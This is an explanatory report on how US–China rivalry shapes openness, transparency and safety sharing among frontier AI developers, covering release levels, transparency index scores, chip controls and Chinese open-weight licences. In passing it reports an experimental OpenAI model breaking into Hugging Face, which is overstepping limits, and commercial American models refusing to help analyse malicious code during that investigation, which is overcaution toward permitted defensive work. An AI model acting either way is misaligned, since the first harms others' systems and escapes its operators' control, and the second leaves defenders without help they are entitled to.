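# How national competition in frontier AI affects openness, safety investment and information sharing

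## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, are nearly all American or Chinese. Until about 2019, AI developers released most of their language models openly. Several now treat their models and research as commercial assets, and the American and Chinese governments treat them as national assets. People worried about this change argue that competition is making AI more secretive and less safe.

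Set out in full, the worry is a chain of claims:

1. Rivalry makes developers publish less. They release fewer models that others can download, and less detail about how they built them.
2. Because they publish less, they also share less safety information: test results, incident reports, threat reports and safety methods.
3. Because each developer learns less from the others, and outsiders can check less, each does less safety work or does it worse.

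"Rivalry" has two meanings in this argument. Commercial rivalry is competition between companies for customers, investors and staff. State rivalry is competition between governments for economic and military advantage from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, are commercial rivals under the same government, so how they treat each other is weak evidence of how the US government treats the Chinese government.

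One can accept any one of the three claims and reject the others. For example, one could doubt that rivalry reduces publication, because a company that trails its competitors may give its model away to win users from them, and a government may want its own country's models to become the world's standard. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* encourages American developers to release open models for the second reason, and says such models have "geostrategic value".

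Nor does less publishing have to mean less safety information. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Hogarth quotes in *AI Nationalism*, expected safety and security concerns to reduce the company's publishing while making it more important to share safety research. That was a statement of intent, and whether OpenAI kept to it is a separate question, but nothing in it is contradictory. A method for testing whether a model will help build a weapon is different knowledge from a method for training a stronger model. (The two do overlap. A full account of a safeguard can reveal a good deal about how the developer trained the model.)

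The last claim is the least certain of the three. A developer that cannot read its rivals' safety results may have to repeat their tests, and so spend more on safety while learning less per dollar. Rivalry can also weaken safety work without reducing publication. A developer that publishes everything may still cut its testing from months to weeks so that it can release before a competitor. If rivals follow, the result is a race to the bottom. If staff, customers or the public reward caution, rivals may instead compete to raise their standards, which is a race to the top. More openness would do little to remedy harm that comes from rushed testing.

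### Observing the three outcomes

Openness is the easiest of the three outcomes to observe. Anyone can check whether a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are available for download. Auditors get finer detail by comparing a developer's documents with a checklist. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and usage. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the indicators and the set of companies also changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Such scores also depend on what a company documents, so a company can filter its training data carefully and get no credit because it never described the filtering.

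Outsiders can see only some safety information. Developers publish some of it in system cards, their reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. They share other information privately with each other or with governments, and outsiders may learn that this happens without learning what is shared. Counting published tests can also mislead. Wan and colleagues found that companies commonly disclose risk evaluations but give too little detail for others to reproduce them, and that only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models a company uses internally are even harder for outsiders to examine, but accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets.

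Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer gives to finding and reducing the harms its models could cause. Most of it is in internal budgets, so outsiders rely on proxies such as the size of safety teams, the number of weeks between the end of training and release, the number of safety papers, and how often a company delayed a model because of a test result. The number of papers is a flawed measure for this question because a company that stops publishing its safety research will look like one that has stopped doing it.

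### The steps between open source and closed

Openness comes in degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems whose every component is public. The table adapts that scale and gives one model for each level, based on how the model was first released.

| Step | What outsiders get | Example |
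|---|---|---|
| Open-source | Weights, code and enough information about the data to study, modify and rebuild the model | OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI |
| Open-weight | Weights that anyone may download | DeepSeek's R1 (2025) |
| Gated weights | Weights for applicants whom the developer approves | Meta's first Llama (2023) |
| Closed, with programming access | A connection through which customers' software can query the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) |
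| Closed, with hosted access | A website or app | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Unreleased | Whatever the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher (2021) |

People often confuse the top two steps, open-weight and open-source release. Whoever holds a model's weights can run it, alter it and strip out its safeguards, but cannot tell from the weights alone what data went into it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases for disclosure on 24 indicators of how developers carried out pretraining, the long first stage of training on large bodies of text. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.2 indicators on average and the 14 open-source entries met 16.1. The lowest open-source score, 14, was above the highest open-weight score, 10. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since a release must include code and data to count as open-source. But the results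 also show how little comes with the weights. None of the 27 open-weight entries provided its training code. Even OLMo 3 met only 17 of the 24 indicators.

Companies that release their models' weights may still disclose little about risk or anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30 out of 100 in the transparency index, below the average for all thirteen companies.

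Lower down the table, the developer keeps more control. It can watch how customers use a closed model, limit the number of queries and cut off anyone who abuses it. Gated weights fall in the middle, because the developer approves each user but an approved user can pass a copy to someone else. A model can also move between steps. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by offering hosted access first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

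### The rivalry between the United States and China

China's State Council put AI at the centre of national strategy on 20 July 2017, when it released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. It also lists "Open-Source and Open" among its four basic principles, and the same paragraph calls for military and civilian researchers to share results. Chinese policy therefore treated openness as a means of competing from the start.

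The following June Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, named the wider pattern "AI nationalism" in an essay of that title. He predicted that progress in machine learning would push governments into an arms race, in which they would subsidise national champions, block foreign takeovers and perhaps nationalise companies. He used "arms race" mostly figuratively. He also asked whether leading laboratories or countries would "go dark" and stop publishing some of their research.

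American policy turned to hardware through export controls, which are rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Chips suit such controls because developers need thousands of advanced ones to train a frontier model, and a government can trace a chip more easily than an idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced new controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips, and stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. The official reasons were weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, though one official also pointed to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.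 The announcement contained no limits on research papers or model weights.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 and let anyone download its weights. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value. That July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release, promised a supportive environment for open models, and told intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects.

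By late 2026 US chip controls also covered rented computing power. Chinese companies had been training models on American chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. This remote access made up nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI computing power, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. To stop this, the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). China has also restricted trade, in effect blocking imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that Washington had approved for sale there, to push its companies towards Chinese chips.

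Estimates of the American lead mostly fall between three and nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six or seven months, and at 13 or 14 if Chinese developers could no longer draw on American work. They do this through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), smuggled chips, theft and reading published American research, among other ways. The United States therefore has at least a plausible motive for publishing less, and it is not obvious how large a lead would remove that motive. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

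Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, followed by xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. China's field is more crowded. Its best-known developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen), but ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, StepFun, Xiaomi and Meituan also train their own models. The leading American models are mostly closed, while Chinese companies are major developers of open-weight models.

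### Four possible causes of closure

Suppose a developer has stopped publishing. Rivalry is one explanation among several, and each leads to somewhat different expectations:

- If commercial rivalry is the cause, the developer should hide its methods from every competitor, including those in the same city.
- State rivalry should produce a different pattern, in which developers or governments keep from foreigners what they would still share at home.
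- Fear of misuse should lead a developer to withhold dangerous capabilities from everyone, whatever its competitors do, and to go on sharing safety findings freely.
- The cost of training should matter most for weights, and more as models grow dearer. Users who can run a model themselves have less reason to pay its developer, and that would be true even of a developer with no rivals. Test results and incident reports bring in no revenue, so cost gives little reason to hide them.

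Developers' stated reasons are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training methods from its technical report, citing both competition and safety, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts. Both reasons may have been sincere, but a company that closes a model for profit also has an incentive to cite safety.

Timing is better evidence of what caused the closure. In Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022, models became more open until the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and more restricted afterwards. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the shift towards secret weights and training methods to GPT-3, in 2020. Both dates are at least two years before the chip controls and more than four years before R1, so neither event can have started the closure, though both may have deepened it. This does not entirely rule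 out state rivalry as a cause, since China's plan dates from 2017. Solaiman also found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) tended to be open and more powerful ones closed, but high costs, fear of misuse or commercial rivalry could each explain that pattern.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which is evidence against the claim that rivalry between states is enough to make developers close their models. It is also evidence against commercial rivalry being enough, because Gul describes Chinese companies as competing with one another as fiercely as with foreign ones. Perhaps openness depends on a developer's place in the race, with leaders withholding what followers release. Transparency also varies within one country. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index and xAI scored 14, though both are American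 companies facing the same foreign rival. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, rather than pressures on the industry as a whole. However, IBM sells mainly to businesses and is not competing to build the most capable model, so its score is weak evidence of how much a frontier developer could disclose without hurting its competitive position.

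Closure that begins for other reasons can also produce rivalry between states. Hogarth expected laboratories to withhold some research for fear of malicious users, and thought this could bring on a Cold War dynamic.

Some recent secrecy may never be attributable to a single cause. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American developers now obscure their models' chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, which makes distillation harder. The suspected distillers are Chinese companies, several of which deny the practice, and they compete with the American developers for the same customers. Hiding the working therefore protects both a business and a national lead. The cause can't be identified from who is kept out, because a distiller can pose as an ordinary customer and developers therefore have to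 hide the working from everyone, including Americans.

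## How open was frontier AI research, and why did it close?

AI developers used to publish their models' weights, the technical details of how they built them, and papers on new methods. OpenAI began holding back weights in 2019, the leading American developers mostly stopped giving model sizes and training details in 2023, and Google tightened its rules on research papers between 2023 and 2025. Some decisions favored openness, notably Meta's in 2023 and OpenAI's in 2025. The developers usually gave reasons for their decisions, and these can be compared with the dates.

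### Open by default, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI started on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Amazon Web Services and others. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It may have qualified its commitment to openness slightly even then, since MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it as wanting AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

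Commercial laboratories also often shared their work in papers, although commercial interests guided the research (Fortune, 2015). The most consequential of these papers was *Attention Is All You Need*, which eight Google researchers published in June 2017. It introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that processes the words of a passage in parallel and learns how much each one matters to the others. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model a year later (the T stands for "transformer"), which helped it become Google's strongest competitor. Nearly every frontier language model since has used some version of the transformer.

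OpenAI's leaders expected early on to become less open. In January 2016, when OpenAI was less than a month old and had no product to protect, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and other founders that it would make sense to share less as the company got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

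OpenAI made a version of this plan public in its 2018 charter, but cited only safety and security as reasons, not keeping its work from competitors. It did worry that the late stages of AI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

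OpenAI was already thinking about rivalry between countries. In April 2018, Clark (2018) testified for OpenAI to a congressional subcommittee and recommended policies to "let the US lead development of AI", so that the country could coordinate the global response to the technology. He attached the new charter to his testimony. The word "security" in the charter is vague enough to cover foreign governments, but OpenAI did not make that connection explicit.

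### Withholding the weights

OpenAI first acted on the charter's warning in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, and it cited the charter in support.

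The delay was short, and outsiders could partly undo it. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University trained and released a copy of similar size with about $50,000 of computing power. They argued that if they could do it, so could people with worse intentions. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

GPT-3 was a bigger break from openness, because OpenAI has never released its weights. The May 2020 paper still gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its design and the mixture of data used to train it. But when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to users that June, it offered access only through a paid service. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the model was too expensive for most people to run themselves, and a service would let OpenAI cut off people who misused it.

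Only the third of these reasons resembles the argument about GPT-2. In the meantime, OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it. Cost alone could explain the decision, but rivalry may have mattered indirectly, since it was one reason OpenAI needed so much money. In December 2018, Musk had told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change in resources they had no chance of remaining relevant next to Google and its British laboratory, DeepMind.

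For the next two years, the leading laboratories withheld weights but kept publishing methods. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published in March 2022, showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Any competitor could use that result to get a better model for the same money. Sifted reported that DeepMind's researchers produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers that year, behind only Meta and the rest of Google.

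### Withholding technical details and papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI companies began to publish less about their methods. The clearest case is the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, which gave test results and a long account of the model's risks but no details of its size or training. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition mattered more at the time, because many companies wanted to build the same thing, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to favour openness, because it made no sense to release something extremely powerful to everyone. His remarks are better evidence than most stated reasons because he was admitting to a commercial motive.

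Google also became less open about its research at about the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told his staff in February to stop sharing research until the company had turned it into products.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which now combined Google's two main AI laboratories, had further restricted publication. Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to the article's text as reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. A former researcher told the newspaper that DeepMind now cared more about products and less about sharing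 results for the public good, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Researchers also said the company held back work that showed Google's models to be weaker and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' summary, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Former employees may remember the old days too fondly. An embargo also only delays publication, but in a field where leads last months, a paper that comes out six months late may be much less useful to a competitor.

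When OpenAI released o1, its first model with a long chain of thought, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and its wish to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI made this decision four months before DeepSeek released R1.

### Meta and OpenAI change direction

For several years, Meta was the main American exception. In May 2022 it released OPT, a family of models meant to match GPT-3, together with training code and a logbook of the problems its engineers ran into. Only approved researchers could get the largest version. Meta released the first Llama on similar terms in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted the weights online.

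Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and this time anyone could download it and use it in a business. But the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. Few companies are that large, and most of those are Meta's competitors.

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time, and described its training in a long paper. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in an open letter that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. He answered the objection that open models help China by arguing that China could probably steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mainly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

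Meta then became less open in stages. In April 2025 it released the weights of Llama 4 but no technical report, as Wan and colleagues point out. That July Zuckerberg wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without releasing the weights. Zuckerberg cited safety, but by then Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure and had to show investors a return. Meta was behind its competitors when it announced the change, which fits poorly with the idea that leaders withhold what followers release.

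OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Days after R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. At the gpt-oss launch, he said he wanted the world to build on open AI from the United States that reflected democratic values. OpenAI also disclosed that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, the kind of figure it withholds for its closed models. But in OpenAI's own tests, the larger model roughly matched o4-mini, a small model already on sale, and two days later the company released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model.

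### Measuring disclosure

Individual decisions could mislead, since the famous ones may not be typical. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has had three editions, is the main attempt to measure disclosure over time. A company gets one point for each of the 100 indicators it meets. Two researchers score every company separately and then settle their disagreements, after which the company can contest the result.

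The table shows the scores of the five frontier developers that appear in all three. These are calculated from the 2025 scores and year-to-year changes that Wan and colleagues report.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies in the edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

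These five developers averaged 38 in 2023, about 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025, but their ranking changed. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the five in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025, while Amazon more than tripled its score from a very low start.

Unfortunately, the index's method also changed considerably. The 2023 index used only information that was already public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but covered 14 developers instead of 10 and used reports that the companies were asked to submit. In these reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so much of the rise in 2024 came from the request for reports. The 2025 index kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Some of the old indicators also became harder to meet.

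Fewer companies cooperated in 2025 as well. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index. The researchers compiled reports for the remaining companies, which scored about half as high as those that submitted their own. Anthropic's report was compiled by the researchers, so its five-point drop may not mean that it became less transparent.

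A harder test cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 on the same test. Some companies also stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta used to state the type and number of its chips but now states only the type. These reversals are better evidence of growing secrecy than the averages, but Wan and colleagues give only a handful.

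The 2025 edition is more reliable for describing a single year. Five of the thirteen companies disclosed the size of their training data: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, an American company that sells to businesses. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power the final training run took, or what the model cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most 3 of the 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources behind their models.

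A second set of counts, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers more models in less detail. It uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, developers released 80 without training code and only 4 with fully open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. The most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 models, was an API, which lets customers' software connect to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. As a result, the largest reported models have stayed at around a trillion parameters for three years, while the computing power used in training, which outsiders can estimate, has kept growing.

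Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for reasons such as high performance or many citations, so the list is not a random sample. Companies made 87 of the 95 models and universities only one. Academics have more reason to publish their code, so some of the trend may have come from academics dropping off the list rather than from companies changing their policies.

### More papers, but not about frontier models

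The total number of AI papers has meanwhile grown quickly, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024 by Stanford HAI's count. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers before formal publication, received 20,569 papers across all subjects in September 2024 and a record 40,363 in September 2026. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, but the total still rose to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The AI section alone grew more than sixfold in two years, The Insider (2026) reports.

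The number of AI papers can grow like this even while frontier developers keep their research secret. Among 2024 AI papers whose authors' employers are known, 68% came from universities and about 11% from companies, only a few of which train frontier models. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped publishing, the total would hardly change. Boboris also attributes part of the recent increase to AI tools that make papers quicker to produce, so the number of papers has become a poor measure of how much researchers are learning from each other.

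### Do the dates and reasons point to rivalry?

The table lists the main decisions with the reasons that the developers gave in public.

| Date | Decision | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2 | Misuse |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 only as a service | Revenue, running costs, misuse |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's technical details | Competition, safety |
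| July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 | Independence from competitors' platforms, American leadership |
| September 2024 | OpenAI hides o1's working | User experience, competitive advantage, monitoring |
| July 2025 | Meta says it will release less | Safety |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss | Wider access, an open alternative built in the United States |

The first two decisions came too early to be responses to the chip controls or to R1, which Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. Fear of misuse and the need for revenue are enough to explain both decisions.

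Dates are less helpful for 2023 because the chip controls and ChatGPT arrived within two months of each other. A developer that became secretive in early 2023 could have been reacting to either. We therefore have to rely more on the stated reasons, which point to other companies. Sutskever spoke of companies that wanted to build the same thing as OpenAI. Dean's instruction tied publication to Google's products, and the Financial Times described investors' fear that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. Google's first restrictions also came almost two years before R1.

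The companies' replies to the transparency index fit this reading. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage. Google wrote that exact figures for computing power could give competitors an idea of its approach, and that "bad actors" might use them to work out more. Neither company mentions China or national security in the replies that Wan and colleagues quote.

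In this record, developers mention their country when they explain why they are releasing a model. Zuckerberg and Altman both presented open weights as a way for the United States to stay ahead. Companies choose which reasons to publish, however, and a developer worried about Chinese espionage might prefer not to say so, particularly if it employs Chinese researchers or hopes for Chinese customers. Still, American politicians have welcomed talk of competition with China for years, so a company that closed a model for that reason would have had little cause to hide it.

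The cost of building models probably reinforced commercial rivalry. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose least about the models that seem to have taken the most computing power to train. IBM, which discloses nearly everything, says its model cost $10 million in total, so it had much less to lose from disclosure.

Training data is partly a separate case. Companies have scored badly on it in every edition of the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits are one reason, since a developer that lists its sources may provide evidence for people who want to sue it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. Developers that release their weights face the same risk, which may be why Meta and DeepSeek disclose the size of their training data but little about where it came from.

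## Why do Chinese developers publish model weights that American ones withhold?

Chinese developers are the main counterexample to the claim that state rivalry makes AI research more secretive. They are in a weaker position in that rivalry than American developers, and American chip controls limit what they can build. Yet since January 2025 they have published the weights of a series of models close to the frontier, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept their best models closed. But the Chinese companies have attached more conditions to their releases as their models improved, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls that would cover their strongest models.

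### What the companies publish and what they keep

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. DeepSeek's paper explained how the company taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the correct ones. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or training code.

Alibaba has published Qwen models since 2023, and other developers have built on them heavily. The company counts more than 460 Qwen releases, 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. But until summer 2026 it kept its strongest line, Max, closed.

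The largest open-weight models came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup. Its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Within a day K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for coding web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot conceded that the model still trailed the best American ones overall.

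Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. It released a technical report and three of its training tools with them, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that nobody could rebuild the model from scratch, because Moonshot described how it had collected its training data but did not release the data.

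The 47-page report still contained much that competitors could use. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, traces several parts of K3 to methods that DeepSeek had published, and lists improvements that DeepSeek could now copy in return. DeepSeek and Moonshot learn from each other's papers even though they compete for the same users.

The licences have become stricter, however:

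| Model | Weights published | Main condition on commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Keep the copyright notice |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Companies that sell access to models and have revenue over $20 million in 12 months need an agreement with Moonshot |
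| Qwen3.8-Max | Summer 2026 | Companies that sell access to models or AI work assistants and have revenue over $50 million in 12 months need a separate licence |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Similar agreement for companies that sell access; large products must display the model's name |

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls its licence a version of the MIT licence and describes K3 as "open weight" rather than open source. A new condition in the licence lets Moonshot ask larger hosting companies for a share of what users pay them. Most users will pay a hosting company because hardly anyone can run K3 at home. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips.

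With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also began to hold back a capability. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data because it did not want to push an open-weight model to its limits in offensive hacking. The released model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The reduction is modest, but it fits a fear of misuse, since it applied to everyone, including Chinese users, and Moonshot still published the weights.

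### Why they give models away

Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, kept its flagship closed in 2024. Its head of product, Li Zixuan, said that R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by giving its model away and then earn money from paid access. Li also said that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market at all, because customers there would not accept a Chinese company's API (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Publishing the weights gets around some of this distrust because an American company can run the model on its own servers and send no data to China. Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist, has argued that who operates the server matters more than who made the model, according to Semafor.

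This seems to have worked. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report cited in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). American companies also use Chinese models for work that American models refuse. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the platform Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack because commercial American models would not analyse some of the malicious code.

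Open release also attracts investors and staff, according to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026). Moonshot has raised money while giving its weights away. Investors recently valued it at about $50 billion, and its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Mint quotes.

Of the motives for publishing weights, the shortage of chips may matter most to this report's question, because American policy helped to create it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. A company with few chips has to divide them between serving customers and training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve the customers. After launching K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing power. On the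 day it published the weights, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter. Cheung and Wang also say that published weights let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to the models, which makes the whole industry less dependent on Nvidia.

Open weights can also undercut American prices. Any company with servers can offer the model, so competition between hosts should push the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains. K3 only partly fits this pattern. Most of its seven providers charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, perhaps because the larger ones now owe Moonshot a share. Moonshot cut its own prices by a third for K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

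These are mostly companies' motives, but the Chinese government has its own. Its ministries, banks and armed forces can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no provider can cut them off. Open models also help Beijing win influence in developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept Chinese technical standards. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judge in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support has contributed substantially to these models' success but is not the only cause, and they warn that the support may not last.

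### What Xi said about openness

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Some commentators concluded that China had committed itself to open-weight models regardless of the risks.

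Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, thinks they misread it. Openness was the first of Xi's four points, and the second was that AI must be "secure and controllable". Xi ended by calling for better measures against "loss of control". The phrase about open source goes back to China's 2017 AI plan, which predates today's language models and used the phrase to mean sharing technology in general. On this reading, Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

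Other specialists read the speech in much the same way. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, found that the line on open source nearly repeated one from 2023, and would have expected a stronger endorsement from a leadership fully committed to open source. Xi also referred to "loss of control". Specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* think he probably meant loss of control over AI systems themselves, but they doubt that the phrase shows a settled concern about misaligned AI.

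Webster expects officials to restrict releases only if they see risks that outweigh the benefits and that they cannot reduce in other ways. He doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, and the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

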